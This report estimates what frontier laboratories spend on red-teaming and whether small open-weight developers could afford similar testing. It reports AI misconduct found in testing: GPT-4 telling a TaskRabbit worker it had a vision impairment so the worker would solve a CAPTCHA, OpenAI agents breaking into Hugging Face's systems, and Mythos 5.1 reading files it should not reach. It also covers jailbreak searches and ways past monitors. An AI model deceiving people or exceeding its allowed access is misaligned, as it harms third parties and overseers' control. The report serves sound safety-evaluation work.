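# What frontier laboratories spend on red-teaming, and what small open-model developers could afford

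## What testing before release involves and how its cost is counted

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model produce harmful output or behave dangerously in order to find its flaws. Frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most capable models, do this before a release, using their own staff and outside specialists. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has worked with outside testers on its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They call the method "resource intensive" and concede that organizations with less money may not be able to use it at scale, but they don't say how much it costs.

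Many startups, university and nonprofit laboratories, and volunteer collectives publish models that anyone can download, on budgets far below a frontier laboratory's. Whether they could afford the same testing depends on what the testing involves and which of its costs one counts.

### Four kinds of testing

In red-teaming proper, people look for faults without knowing in advance what they will find. A tester may write prompts by hand or have another AI model generate thousands of them. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as an example of a new risk that outside testing revealed.

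A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as virology or computer intrusion, whether or not it would normally refuse. Testers often want a version without safety training, because refusals hide what the model knows. Ahmad and colleagues note that such versions are harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and that engineers may have to prepare them specially, which adds to the cost.

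An uplift study tests whether access to a model changes how well people do a task. Researchers give the same task to two groups, only one of which may use the model, and compare the results. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, advertised for participants in a study of this kind in about 2025, under the title *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)*. Biologists were to write detailed laboratory protocols for a hard problem, half of them with an advanced AI assistant and half with standard research tools. Mercor wanted people with at least five years in a laboratory but no significant experience of virology, presumably because a virologist might have managed without help.

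Safeguard testing covers a model's refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of its users. Testers act as people who want to misuse the model. DALL-E's testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures by describing harmless objects that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

Companies do not keep capability testing and safeguard testing separate. Ahmad and colleagues call both red-teaming, so a published count of "red-teaming hours" may include both. Adding that count to a separate figure for capability evaluation risks counting the same hours twice.

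### Hosted models and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier laboratories keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. If someone finds a flaw after release, the laboratory can retrain the model, add a filter, close the accounts of people who exploit the flaw or withdraw the model. A correction reaches every user because they all use the same copy.

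An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists three difficulties with such models: people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

Releasing a model's weights changes which tests are worth paying for. A user with the weights can remove the filters and train the refusals away, so a good result in safeguard testing is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model. Developers have to rely more on capability evaluation, and a careful developer would also test versions modified the way a misuser might modify them, which takes extra computing time and skilled staff.

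*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also points out that open weights allow more outside research. Independent researchers may examine a model at no cost to its developer, but most of them can start only once the weights are public. Their findings can improve the next model and warn people about the current one, but they don't remove the copies already in circulation.

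### The cost formula

The cost of testing one model is the sum of five terms:

*Cost = (expert hours × hourly rate) + (GPU hours × hourly price) + permanent staff + laboratory and participant costs + cost of delay*

An expert hour is one hour of work by a paid specialist tester. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so some developers convert their GPU hours into "A100-equivalent" hours, the time the same work would take on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

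The cost of permanent staff is easy to overlook because their salaries don't appear in testing budgets. They choose the testers, decide which version of the model the testers see, build the interface, write the instructions and sort the findings, all of which Ahmad and colleagues describe as steps in an ordinary red-teaming campaign. Costs for laboratory work and participants arise mainly in uplift studies, where the organizers pay their subjects and may need bench space and materials.

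The cost of delay is what a developer loses because testing holds back the release. Suppose a model would earn $1 million a week in profit. A three-week testing window (the time testers have with a model before release) would then cost up to $3 million if customers go elsewhere, and much less if they wait. It would cost nothing if the engineers needed those three weeks anyway to prepare the launch. A nonprofit loses no sales but still pays salaries during the delay.

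Some of this spending is needed before any model can be tested, and some recurs with each model. Suppose a developer hires 20 biologists for 40 hours each, at $90 an hour, to write a set of difficult questions and grade trial answers. That is a fixed cost of $72,000. Running the questions on a model takes eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU hours, so at $3 an hour the marginal cost is $576. A laboratory that tests ten models this way spends $77,760, or $7,776 per model. A developer that tests only one spends $72,576.

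Real laboratories do much the same. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used its human testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used GPT-4 again to sort the results. Ahmad and colleagues recommend such reuse because it makes later tests faster and cheaper. A small developer can avoid most of the fixed cost if somebody else publishes a good test. That is less likely in the most dangerous fields, since a detailed test may itself teach someone how to misuse a model. The fixed cost also recurs, because as models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge the answers and old questions no longer distinguish one model from another.

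### What an expert hour costs

Pay is the best-documented part of the cost of hiring experts because recruiting platforms advertise their rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks these platforms' job boards, put the median for red-teaming and AI safety work at $90 an hour for roles open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The median varied widely by platform, from $50 at Mercor and $63 at Alignerr to $95 at Handshake AI and $150 at AfterQuery.

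Biologists with doctorates earn similar rates. In mid-2026 Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* advertisement offered $65 to $70 an hour for writing prompts and judging how models handle sensitive topics in the life sciences. The virus trial paid $100 plus incentives. Two other Mercor advertisements sought research expertise rather than safety work: *Biology Research Expert (PhD)* offered $50 to $70, and *Biology & Biophysics Research Collaborator (Part-time)* offered $80 to $110. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, aims to pay biologists $50 to $100 to write evaluation tasks or to complete them as a human baseline. This is about what the frontier laboratories' recruiters pay, which suggests that small developers should not expect a discount.

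The evidence on pay for security researchers is weaker. The nearest category with good data is software evaluation, where AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) found typical pay of $35 to $140 an hour and a median of $60. Much of that work is ordinary programming, and people who can break into a well-defended system are scarcer, so the upper half of the range is probably a better guide to their pay.

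All these figures are what workers receive. The laboratory pays more, because the platform has to cover its own costs and profit, but the size of the difference isn't given in the advertisements. Recruitment also adds to the cost, and Mercor offered up to $750 for each successful referral to the virus trial. Multiplying pay by hours therefore gives only the minimum a frontier laboratory spends on outside experts.

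Employees cost about as much per hour, but they are a fixed cost because the company pays them whether or not there is a model to test. OpenAI's 2026 vacancy notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists a salary of $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity, and requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that is $79 to $160 an hour before equity and benefits.

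### What a GPU hour costs

The A100 is an old chip and is now cheap to rent. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists it at $1.99 an hour with 40 gigabytes of memory and up to $2.79 with 80. In the summer of 2026, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed lower rates of $1.48 to $2.21 an hour for A100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

Prices for its successor, the H100, vary more, partly because sources measure different things. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large customers can negotiate below the list price, but volunteer collectives mostly cannot. Lambda charges $3.29 to $4.29 for machines rented on demand, and $5.54 to $6.16 for connected clusters of 16 chips or more. Amazon's reserved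 price was between $4.72 and $5.19 in the summer and had reached $5.97 by October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

These prices also change quickly. 정 (2026) reported in September, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, that the H100 went from $2.69 to $3.28 within a month on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. Another market reading, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), was $2.95 on November 28. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so the same GPU hours would cost less than half as much at the later price. A listed price also doesn't guarantee that GPUs are available, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

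The evidence supports the following working values, in US dollars at late-2026 prices.

| Input | Low | High | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert hour, red-teaming in general | $50 | $150 | Good for pay (median $90); too low for the laboratory's full bill |
| Expert hour, biology PhD | $50 | $110 | Fair; a handful of advertisements that agree with one another |
| Expert hour, security researcher | $35 | $140 | Weak; borrowed from software evaluation |
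| A100, one hour | $1.50 | $2.80 | Good; list prices, though the low one predates the autumn's increases |
| H100, one hour | $2.75 | $6.00 | Good for autumn 2026; can move by a fifth in a month |
| Permanent specialist, one year | $158,400 | $320,000 | One employer's range, without equity or benefits |

### Three grades of evidence

Frontier laboratories rarely publish what testing costs them in dollars. They are more willing to publish quantities, such as the expert hours OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. They usually leave out their own employees' time and the cost of the weeks a finished model spent waiting. They also don't disclose what a GPU hour costs them internally. A company that owns its chips, or leases tens of thousands of them, does not pay Lambda's list price, but the chips it uses for testing cannot serve customers at the same time.

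Dollar figures for testing fall into three grades of reliability. The most reliable is a published cost, meaning a sum disclosed by the party that paid or charged it, provided it is clear what the sum covers.

A priced quantity is a count that the developer has published, multiplied by a market price. For example, a thousand hours of outside red-teaming at $50 to $150 an hour would cost $50,000 to $150,000, or $90,000 at the median rate. The dollar figure is an inference, and readers with better prices can recalculate it.

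Outsiders without access to the developer's records have to estimate both the quantity and the price, so the errors multiply. If testing took between 1,000 and 3,000 hours and pay was between $50 and $150 an hour, the cost was between $50,000 and $450,000. Staff time and delay almost always have to be estimated this way, so a total that leaves them out relies less on guesswork but is too low.

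## GPT-4: six months of work and more than fifty outside experts

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. The main source for the seven months in between is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and what the company did about them. It covers in some detail who tested the model and what they found, but does not give the testers' hours, their pay or the budget.

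### Who tested the model, and which versions they had

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, chosen for their previous research or experience. Their expertise was mainly in chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, content moderation, fairness, alignment research, human-computer interaction, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI picked these fields partly because earlier models had shown problems there and users were taking an interest in them.

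OpenAI admits that this method is biased. It favored people with advanced degrees or industry careers, most of them with ties to the United States, Canada or Britain, and risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, interviewed more than a dozen testers for the *Financial Times*. They included a chemical engineer, a teacher of writing at a community college and the founder of a video-editing startup. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African on the team.

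The experts tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one released to the public. The raw model from the first stage of training was too hard for them to use, so OpenAI gave them "GPT-4-early", which it had trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures. Later they received versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on March 10, four days before release.

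The experts tested a version, OpenAI changed the model or its filters, and the experts tested again. Andrew White, the chemical engineer, told Murgia that GPT-4 had proposed a new nerve agent when he prompted it. With added tools, including a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the nerve agent. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the company then collected extra training data so that the model would refuse requests to synthesize dangerous chemicals. Several security testers noticed the model's answers becoming much safer while they worked. This link between what testers found and changes in the model is better evidence that the testing mattered than the number of experts.

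### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

One group of testers, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), had the narrower job of examining whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, which still tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC broke this into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity. Another task was to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace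 for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

GPT-4 could manage steps like that one, but ARC found it ineffective at the task as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges two large limits on this result. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

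ARC was not allowed to fine-tune GPT-4 in its test, which was tolerable because only OpenAI could retrain the model. An open-weight developer that copied the test would also have to budget for fine-tuning, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

### What OpenAI meant by six months

OpenAI described its six months of work on GPT-4 as covering more than testing. In its launch announcement, the company said it spent them "iteratively aligning GPT-4", using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. In the system card, it wrote of six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". People often describe this work as six months of safety testing. The Decoder, for example, wrote in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that "GPT-4 underwent six months of testing".

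Most of that work was engineering. OpenAI paid people to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, trained GPT-4 on their preferences, and used GPT-4 itself to grade whether its refusals were appropriate. It built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare successive versions quickly. It also trained classifiers to detect misuse and worked to reduce the model's factual errors.

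Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the company had spent about six months making the model both safer and easier to use. Some of this work would have happened without any concern for safety. Part of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users, but ChatGPT launched in late November 2022, so their feedback can have shaped at most the last three and a half months of the work.

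The six-month figure is also imprecise. OpenAI wrote that it had been preparing the release since early August, about seven months, and that some safety work, including tests of earlier versions, started before the six months began. Outside testers may well have had access for much of the period, but the experts Murgia interviewed each described 10 to 40 hours of work spread over several months. A small developer that takes "six months of testing" as the standard would therefore overestimate the amount of testing and underestimate the engineering work involved.

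### What the expert hours cost

OpenAI has not published what it paid the experts, so the table estimates the cost for 50 people from Murgia's interviews. The people interviewed worked 10 to 40 hours each, and most were paid about $100 an hour, close to the going rate for such work in 2026.

| Case | Hours per expert | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 | 500 | $50,000 |
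| Middle | 25 | 1,250 | $125,000 |
| High | 40 | 2,000 | $200,000 |

Even the high case is only about one person's working year, but the true figure could be higher. OpenAI engaged "more than" 50 experts, and with 60 the high case rises to $240,000. It is also unclear whether the 50 include ARC's staff, who probably each spent far more than 40 hours building and running the replication tests. On the other hand, the experts who talked to a newspaper may have been the ones who put in the most time, in which case the typical expert worked fewer hours.

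Computing for this kind of manual testing cost almost nothing. At launch OpenAI charged customers $0.06 for 1,000 tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. If GPT-4 produced 20,000 tokens an hour for each expert, about as much as a person can read in that time, the output from 2,000 hours of testing would have cost $2,400 at list price. Automated tests and retraining used far more computing, but no public figure exists for either.

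Staff time is probably the largest omission. OpenAI has not disclosed how many employees worked on GPT-4's safety during the six months. Ten employees paid the $158,400 to $320,000 a year that OpenAI offered a biosafety specialist in 2026 would have cost between $792,000 and $1.6 million over those six months, before equity and benefits. Ten is only an illustration, but at these salaries even three employees would have cost more than the low and middle estimates for all the outside experts.

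The expert work on GPT-4 probably cost between $50,000 and $250,000, and the whole safety effort cost an unknown amount that was certainly much larger. A startup with a few million dollars could pay for the expert work, but whether it could pay for the whole effort depends mostly on its staff and how long it can wait.

### What six months of delay costs

If a model would earn $2 million a month in profit, delaying its release by six months costs up to $12 million, which is 60 times the table's high estimate of the cost of GPT-4's experts.

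OpenAI lost less than such a calculation implies, for two reasons. It couldn't have served everyone who wanted GPT-4 anyway, because at launch it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and capped what paying subscribers could use. The retraining also made the product better. If four of the six months went into improvements customers would have demanded regardless, only the other two should be attributed to safety.

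OpenAI said it took the six months partly to reduce the risk of speeding up a race between AI developers. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI released the model without the further delay.

For a small developer, salaries are usually the larger cost. Five employees at $150,000 a year each cost $375,000 over six months, which is probably more than all of GPT-4's outside experts cost. The loss is smaller if the staff can start on the next model in the meantime, but in a team of five, the same people usually have to answer the testers' questions and fix what they find.

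Grants and computing allocations expire, which is a problem a large company doesn't have. A university laboratory might have 100,000 free A100 hours on a public supercomputer, worth $150,000 to $280,000 at late-2026 rental prices. If the allocation ends while testers are still at work, the laboratory loses the unused hours and can no longer retrain the model to fix a flaw they find. A grant that pays the researchers may also run out, leaving nobody to do the retraining. Volunteers draw no salary, but over six months some will take other jobs or lose interest.

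A small developer can avoid part of this by testing earlier versions during training, as OpenAI did. It then needs to pause only for the last round of testing, on the version it plans to publish.

### Testing windows from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI still took months to test GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to the model from early March to late June 2024. They worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, a total of 170, so some must have taken part in more than one phase.

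Some of this testing came after the release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, about ten weeks after testing began, and in the last phase, testers tried its voice mode in the iPhone app. An earlier OpenAI safety update had put the number of outside experts at more than 70, so the effort apparently grew as the voice features neared completion.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests were less thorough and short of resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) carried the same account. According to Windows Central, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If that is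 right, a week-long test could have missed them.

The best collection of later figures is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which gathers quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the originals, so entries that rest on this collection alone are less certain.

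| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100+ individuals | About 10 weeks before launch, then 6 more | OpenAI; launch date from miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) | miclchen |
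| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

Since late 2024, specialist testers have often had to finish within about a week, but these figures don't show a steady decline. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. In 2026, GPT-5.6 had about a month of outside testing. Comparisons with GPT-4 are also unreliable, because its seven months cover a whole program from recruitment to release, whereas most rows in the table cover one organization's access to one model. Nobody has published how many days ARC spent with GPT-4.

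The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of "systemic risks", the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same number for substantially new systems. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of that minimum. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 included five working days, or 25 percent. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest to the 20-day minimum. METR first received the model on July 10, exactly 20 business days before OpenAI released it on August 7, but had to deliver preliminary results by August 1.

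A short testing period can leave a developer without an outside assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take much longer than the time available, and declined to give a formal assessment.

By July 2026 some testers were complaining to Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days to test a model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, so they ran out of requests before they could finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these problems on access being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has argued that the weeks before release are too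 late to test anyway, since a dangerous model could already do harm inside the company during training.

Outside evaluators' access to the models themselves has improved since GPT-4. OpenAI refused to give ARC the final version of GPT-4, but for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a second version it calls "railfree" (presumably without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's report before publication.

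Usage caps would matter less for an open-weight model, because testers could run it on their own machines. The developer would have to trust them not to leak it before the release, but would not necessarily have to pay them. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for such evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. The harder task for a small developer is getting METR's attention. METR evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, but without the companies' involvement and after the weights were public.

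Waiting the full 20 business days would cost the five-person developer about $58,000 in salaries, roughly what GPT-4's experts cost in the low case.

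## GPT-5 and GPT-5.6: expert hours, GPU hours and permanent staff

OpenAI did not publish how many hours its outside experts spent on GPT-4, but it did for GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that over 400 external testers worked more than 5,000 hours in total. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eleven months later, it listed computing time first, at more than 700,000 GPU hours.

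### Five thousand hours of outside testing

The average GPT-5 tester worked 12.5 hours, near the low end of the 10 to 40 hours that GPT-4's experts described. OpenAI got more testing mainly by recruiting more people, about eight times as many as for GPT-4.

The 5,000 hours cost $250,000 at $50 an hour, $450,000 at the median rate of $90, and $750,000 at $150. At 2,000 hours a year, that is two and a half years of work for one person. An employee on the salary OpenAI offered its biosafety specialist would cost $396,000 to $800,000 over that time, so outsiders were not obviously cheaper. But they brought a range of backgrounds that no single employee has, and they could all work at once.

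The system card describes several campaigns separately. The costs below include only pay at market rates, not recruiters' fees or the organizations' overheads.

| Campaign | Testers | Time | Estimated pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning of violent attacks | 25 specialists from defense, intelligence and law enforcement | Hours unpublished; perhaps 375 | $19,000 to $56,000 |
| Biological weapons, through the developers' interface | 19 biology PhDs | About 380 hours over 10 days | $19,000 to $42,000 |
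| Safeguards as a whole | FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization | 80 hours in one week | $4,000 to $12,000 |
| Instructions hidden in outside content | Two external groups | Two weeks; hours unpublished | No estimate |
| 18 kinds of harm | More than 70 Microsoft experts | Several weeks; hours unpublished | Priced below, with permanent staff |

The 375 hours in the first row are an inference. The specialists compared answers from GPT-5 and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 safer 65 percent of the time, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. A margin of error that small would require about 4,500 independent ratings, or 180 per specialist. If each rating took five minutes, which is a guess, each specialist spent 15 hours, close to the average for the whole effort.

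The biologists' campaign gives the clearest idea of how much experts find in a given time. The biologists worked 20 hours each and together reported 46 possible ways past the safeguards, or one for every 8.2 hours. OpenAI considered the information in only three of them specific enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon. Those three took an average of about 127 hours each to find, which cost $6,300 to $13,900 in pay. According to OpenAI, a monitor that checks the model's answers would have blocked all three.

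FAR.AI spent 80 hours, the equivalent of two people working full time for a week. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible route past the monitoring that badly degraded the model's answers, but nothing that produced good answers while evading every layer. FAR.AI's work and the biologists' campaign together account for 460 of the 5,000 hours, or 9 percent. The rest cannot be assigned to particular campaigns.

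### What the 5,000 hours leave out

As with GPT-4, the largest omission is probably the time of OpenAI's own staff. It is also unclear whether the total includes Microsoft's 70 experts. If each had worked full time for two weeks, they would have put in 5,600 hours, more than the published total. Either they worked part time or most of their hours are missing from the count.

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR also tested the model, and Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations comprising more than 4,600 samples. Some of this work costs OpenAI little or nothing, because taxpayers fund the two government bodies and METR takes no payment. It still uses specialists' time, and a small developer that couldn't get these organizations to test its model would have to pay for a substitute or go without.

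Computing is missing too. Microsoft's team used the open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit to hold almost a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5. A small developer could use the same software and pay only for GPUs. Suppose the developer's model generated 5,000 tokens per conversation, and one H100 produced 2,000 tokens a second, which is realistic for a small model. A million conversations would then take about 700 GPU hours and cost $1,900 to $4,200. Running the models that write the attacks and grade the answers might triple that cost, but it would still be less than the pay for the 19 biologists.

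### GPT-5.6 and 700,000 GPU hours

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the family's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. The company used the 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", which are ways past a model's safeguards that work for many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

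Renting that much time on A100s at $1.50 to $2.80 an hour would cost between $1.05 million and $1.96 million. It is equivalent to running about 970 A100s for 30 days. OpenAI probably used newer chips. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, roughly the ratio of their peak speeds, the search took about 233,000 H100 hours, which would cost $640,000 to $1.4 million to rent. OpenAI doesn't pay retail prices, so its cost may have been lower, but a developer that had to rent the chips would probably pay about a million dollars or more.

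At $90 an hour, $1.05 million to $1.96 million would pay for 11,700 to 21,800 expert hours, two to four times as many as outside experts spent on GPT-5.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of computer-security tasks. With the blocking systems off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent for Sol without the jailbreak, so it barely reduced the model's ability. With the blocking systems on, the success rate was 10.0 percent in the first round of internal testing and fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened those systems.

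That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity every time, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for those it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the exact wording of the policies and how the monitors had classified each message. Their success still shows that a million dollars' worth of automated search left flaws that a few skilled people could find quickly.

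Four private red-teaming organizations also had access from June 3, 36 days before the release. Their hours are unpublished. If each matched FAR.AI's 80 hours a week on GPT-5 for five weeks, the total would be 1,600 hours, or $80,000 to $240,000 in pay. The hours and the pay rate are both estimates, so this range is much less reliable than the one for GPT-5.

### Why computers took over part of the work

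Searching by hand gets more expensive as safeguards improve. The GPT-5 biologists needed 127 hours for each serious finding, and a better-defended model would presumably have taken more. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after every fix, but a human team must be available again each time the engineers change something.

The misuse that worries OpenAI has also changed. A dangerous answer about biology may fit on a page, and a biologist can judge it in a few minutes. In the CyberGym tests, the model worked through hundreds of steps with software tools, and an attack counted only if it got past the safeguards throughout. Checking one attack means running the model for a long time on many tasks, which takes many GPU hours but little human attention.

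The apparent shift from expert hours to GPU hours may partly reflect what OpenAI chose to publish. It also ran automated tests on GPT-5, but did not say how much computing they took, and it used human experts on GPT-5.6 too. The 5,000 expert hours for GPT-5 and the 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6 therefore measure different parts of the red-teaming budget, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the total grew.

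OpenAI later described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models and improve with practice. Training an attacker is a fixed cost that a company can spread over many releases. OpenAI also said it would continue automated red-teaming after GPT-5.6's launch, which makes part of its testing budget an operating expense.

### Safeguards that exist only on a server

Much of this money went into testing the safeguards around the model. GPT-5 had a fast classifier that flagged conversations about biology and a second, slower model that checked whether an answer was safe to show. For Sol and the mid-sized GPT-5.6 model, Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. The company also scans for suspicious patterns across conversations and can ban the accounts responsible.

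All of this depends on OpenAI running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such filters out, so the relevant CyberGym result for developers of open-weight models is the 83 percent success rate with the blocking systems turned off.

OpenAI sorted its GPT-5 campaigns into three groups and named two of them after safeguards, one for the developers' interface and one for ChatGPT. It didn't say how the 5,000 hours were divided among the groups. The biologists and FAR.AI both worked through the developers' interface, so testing of these hosted safeguards took at least 9 percent of the hours and probably a good deal more. For GPT-5.6, almost all the published quantities describe testing of this kind, since the automated search and the work by the four private organizations were both meant to defeat the model and its safeguards together.

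Sol also went through capability evaluations. Irregular, a security company, gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and it solved 19. Results like these remain informative when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Some safeguard testing is useful for open weights too. Developers can train the model to refuse attacks that succeeded in testing. Those refusals are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy has them until somebody trains them away, which may be enough to stop a casual misuser.

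Anthropic's products illustrate the difference that hosted safeguards make. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, passes queries on some topics to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5, for a small group of security professionals and infrastructure providers, has some of these safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity skills, Fable 5 performed about as well as the weaker model, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the company published the weights, anyone could run the model without the hosted safeguards. It kept the same arrangement for the versions it released in November, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

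### GPT-6 Astra: a smaller number that measures less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that "one measured portion" of the automated red-teaming took 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. At the prices used above, those hours would cost $300,000 to $560,000.

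This does not mean that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6, because the 200,000 hours cover only the time Astra spent answering. They exclude the time used by the models that attacked it and the models that helped them, and OpenAI calls the figure a partial accounting. The company also considers its newer attackers more efficient, so a GPU hour in September may have produced more testing than one in July. Four private organizations again tested the safeguards, and this time they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

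Astra also involved delays that expert hours and GPU hours don't measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. During the pause, OpenAI improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

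Testing a model that is good at hacking thus requires secure facilities, which are a fixed cost. In a milder incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity, its Mythos 5.1 model exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Most small developers' models are far less capable, so ordinary isolation may be enough for them, but they will have to spend more on security if their models catch up.

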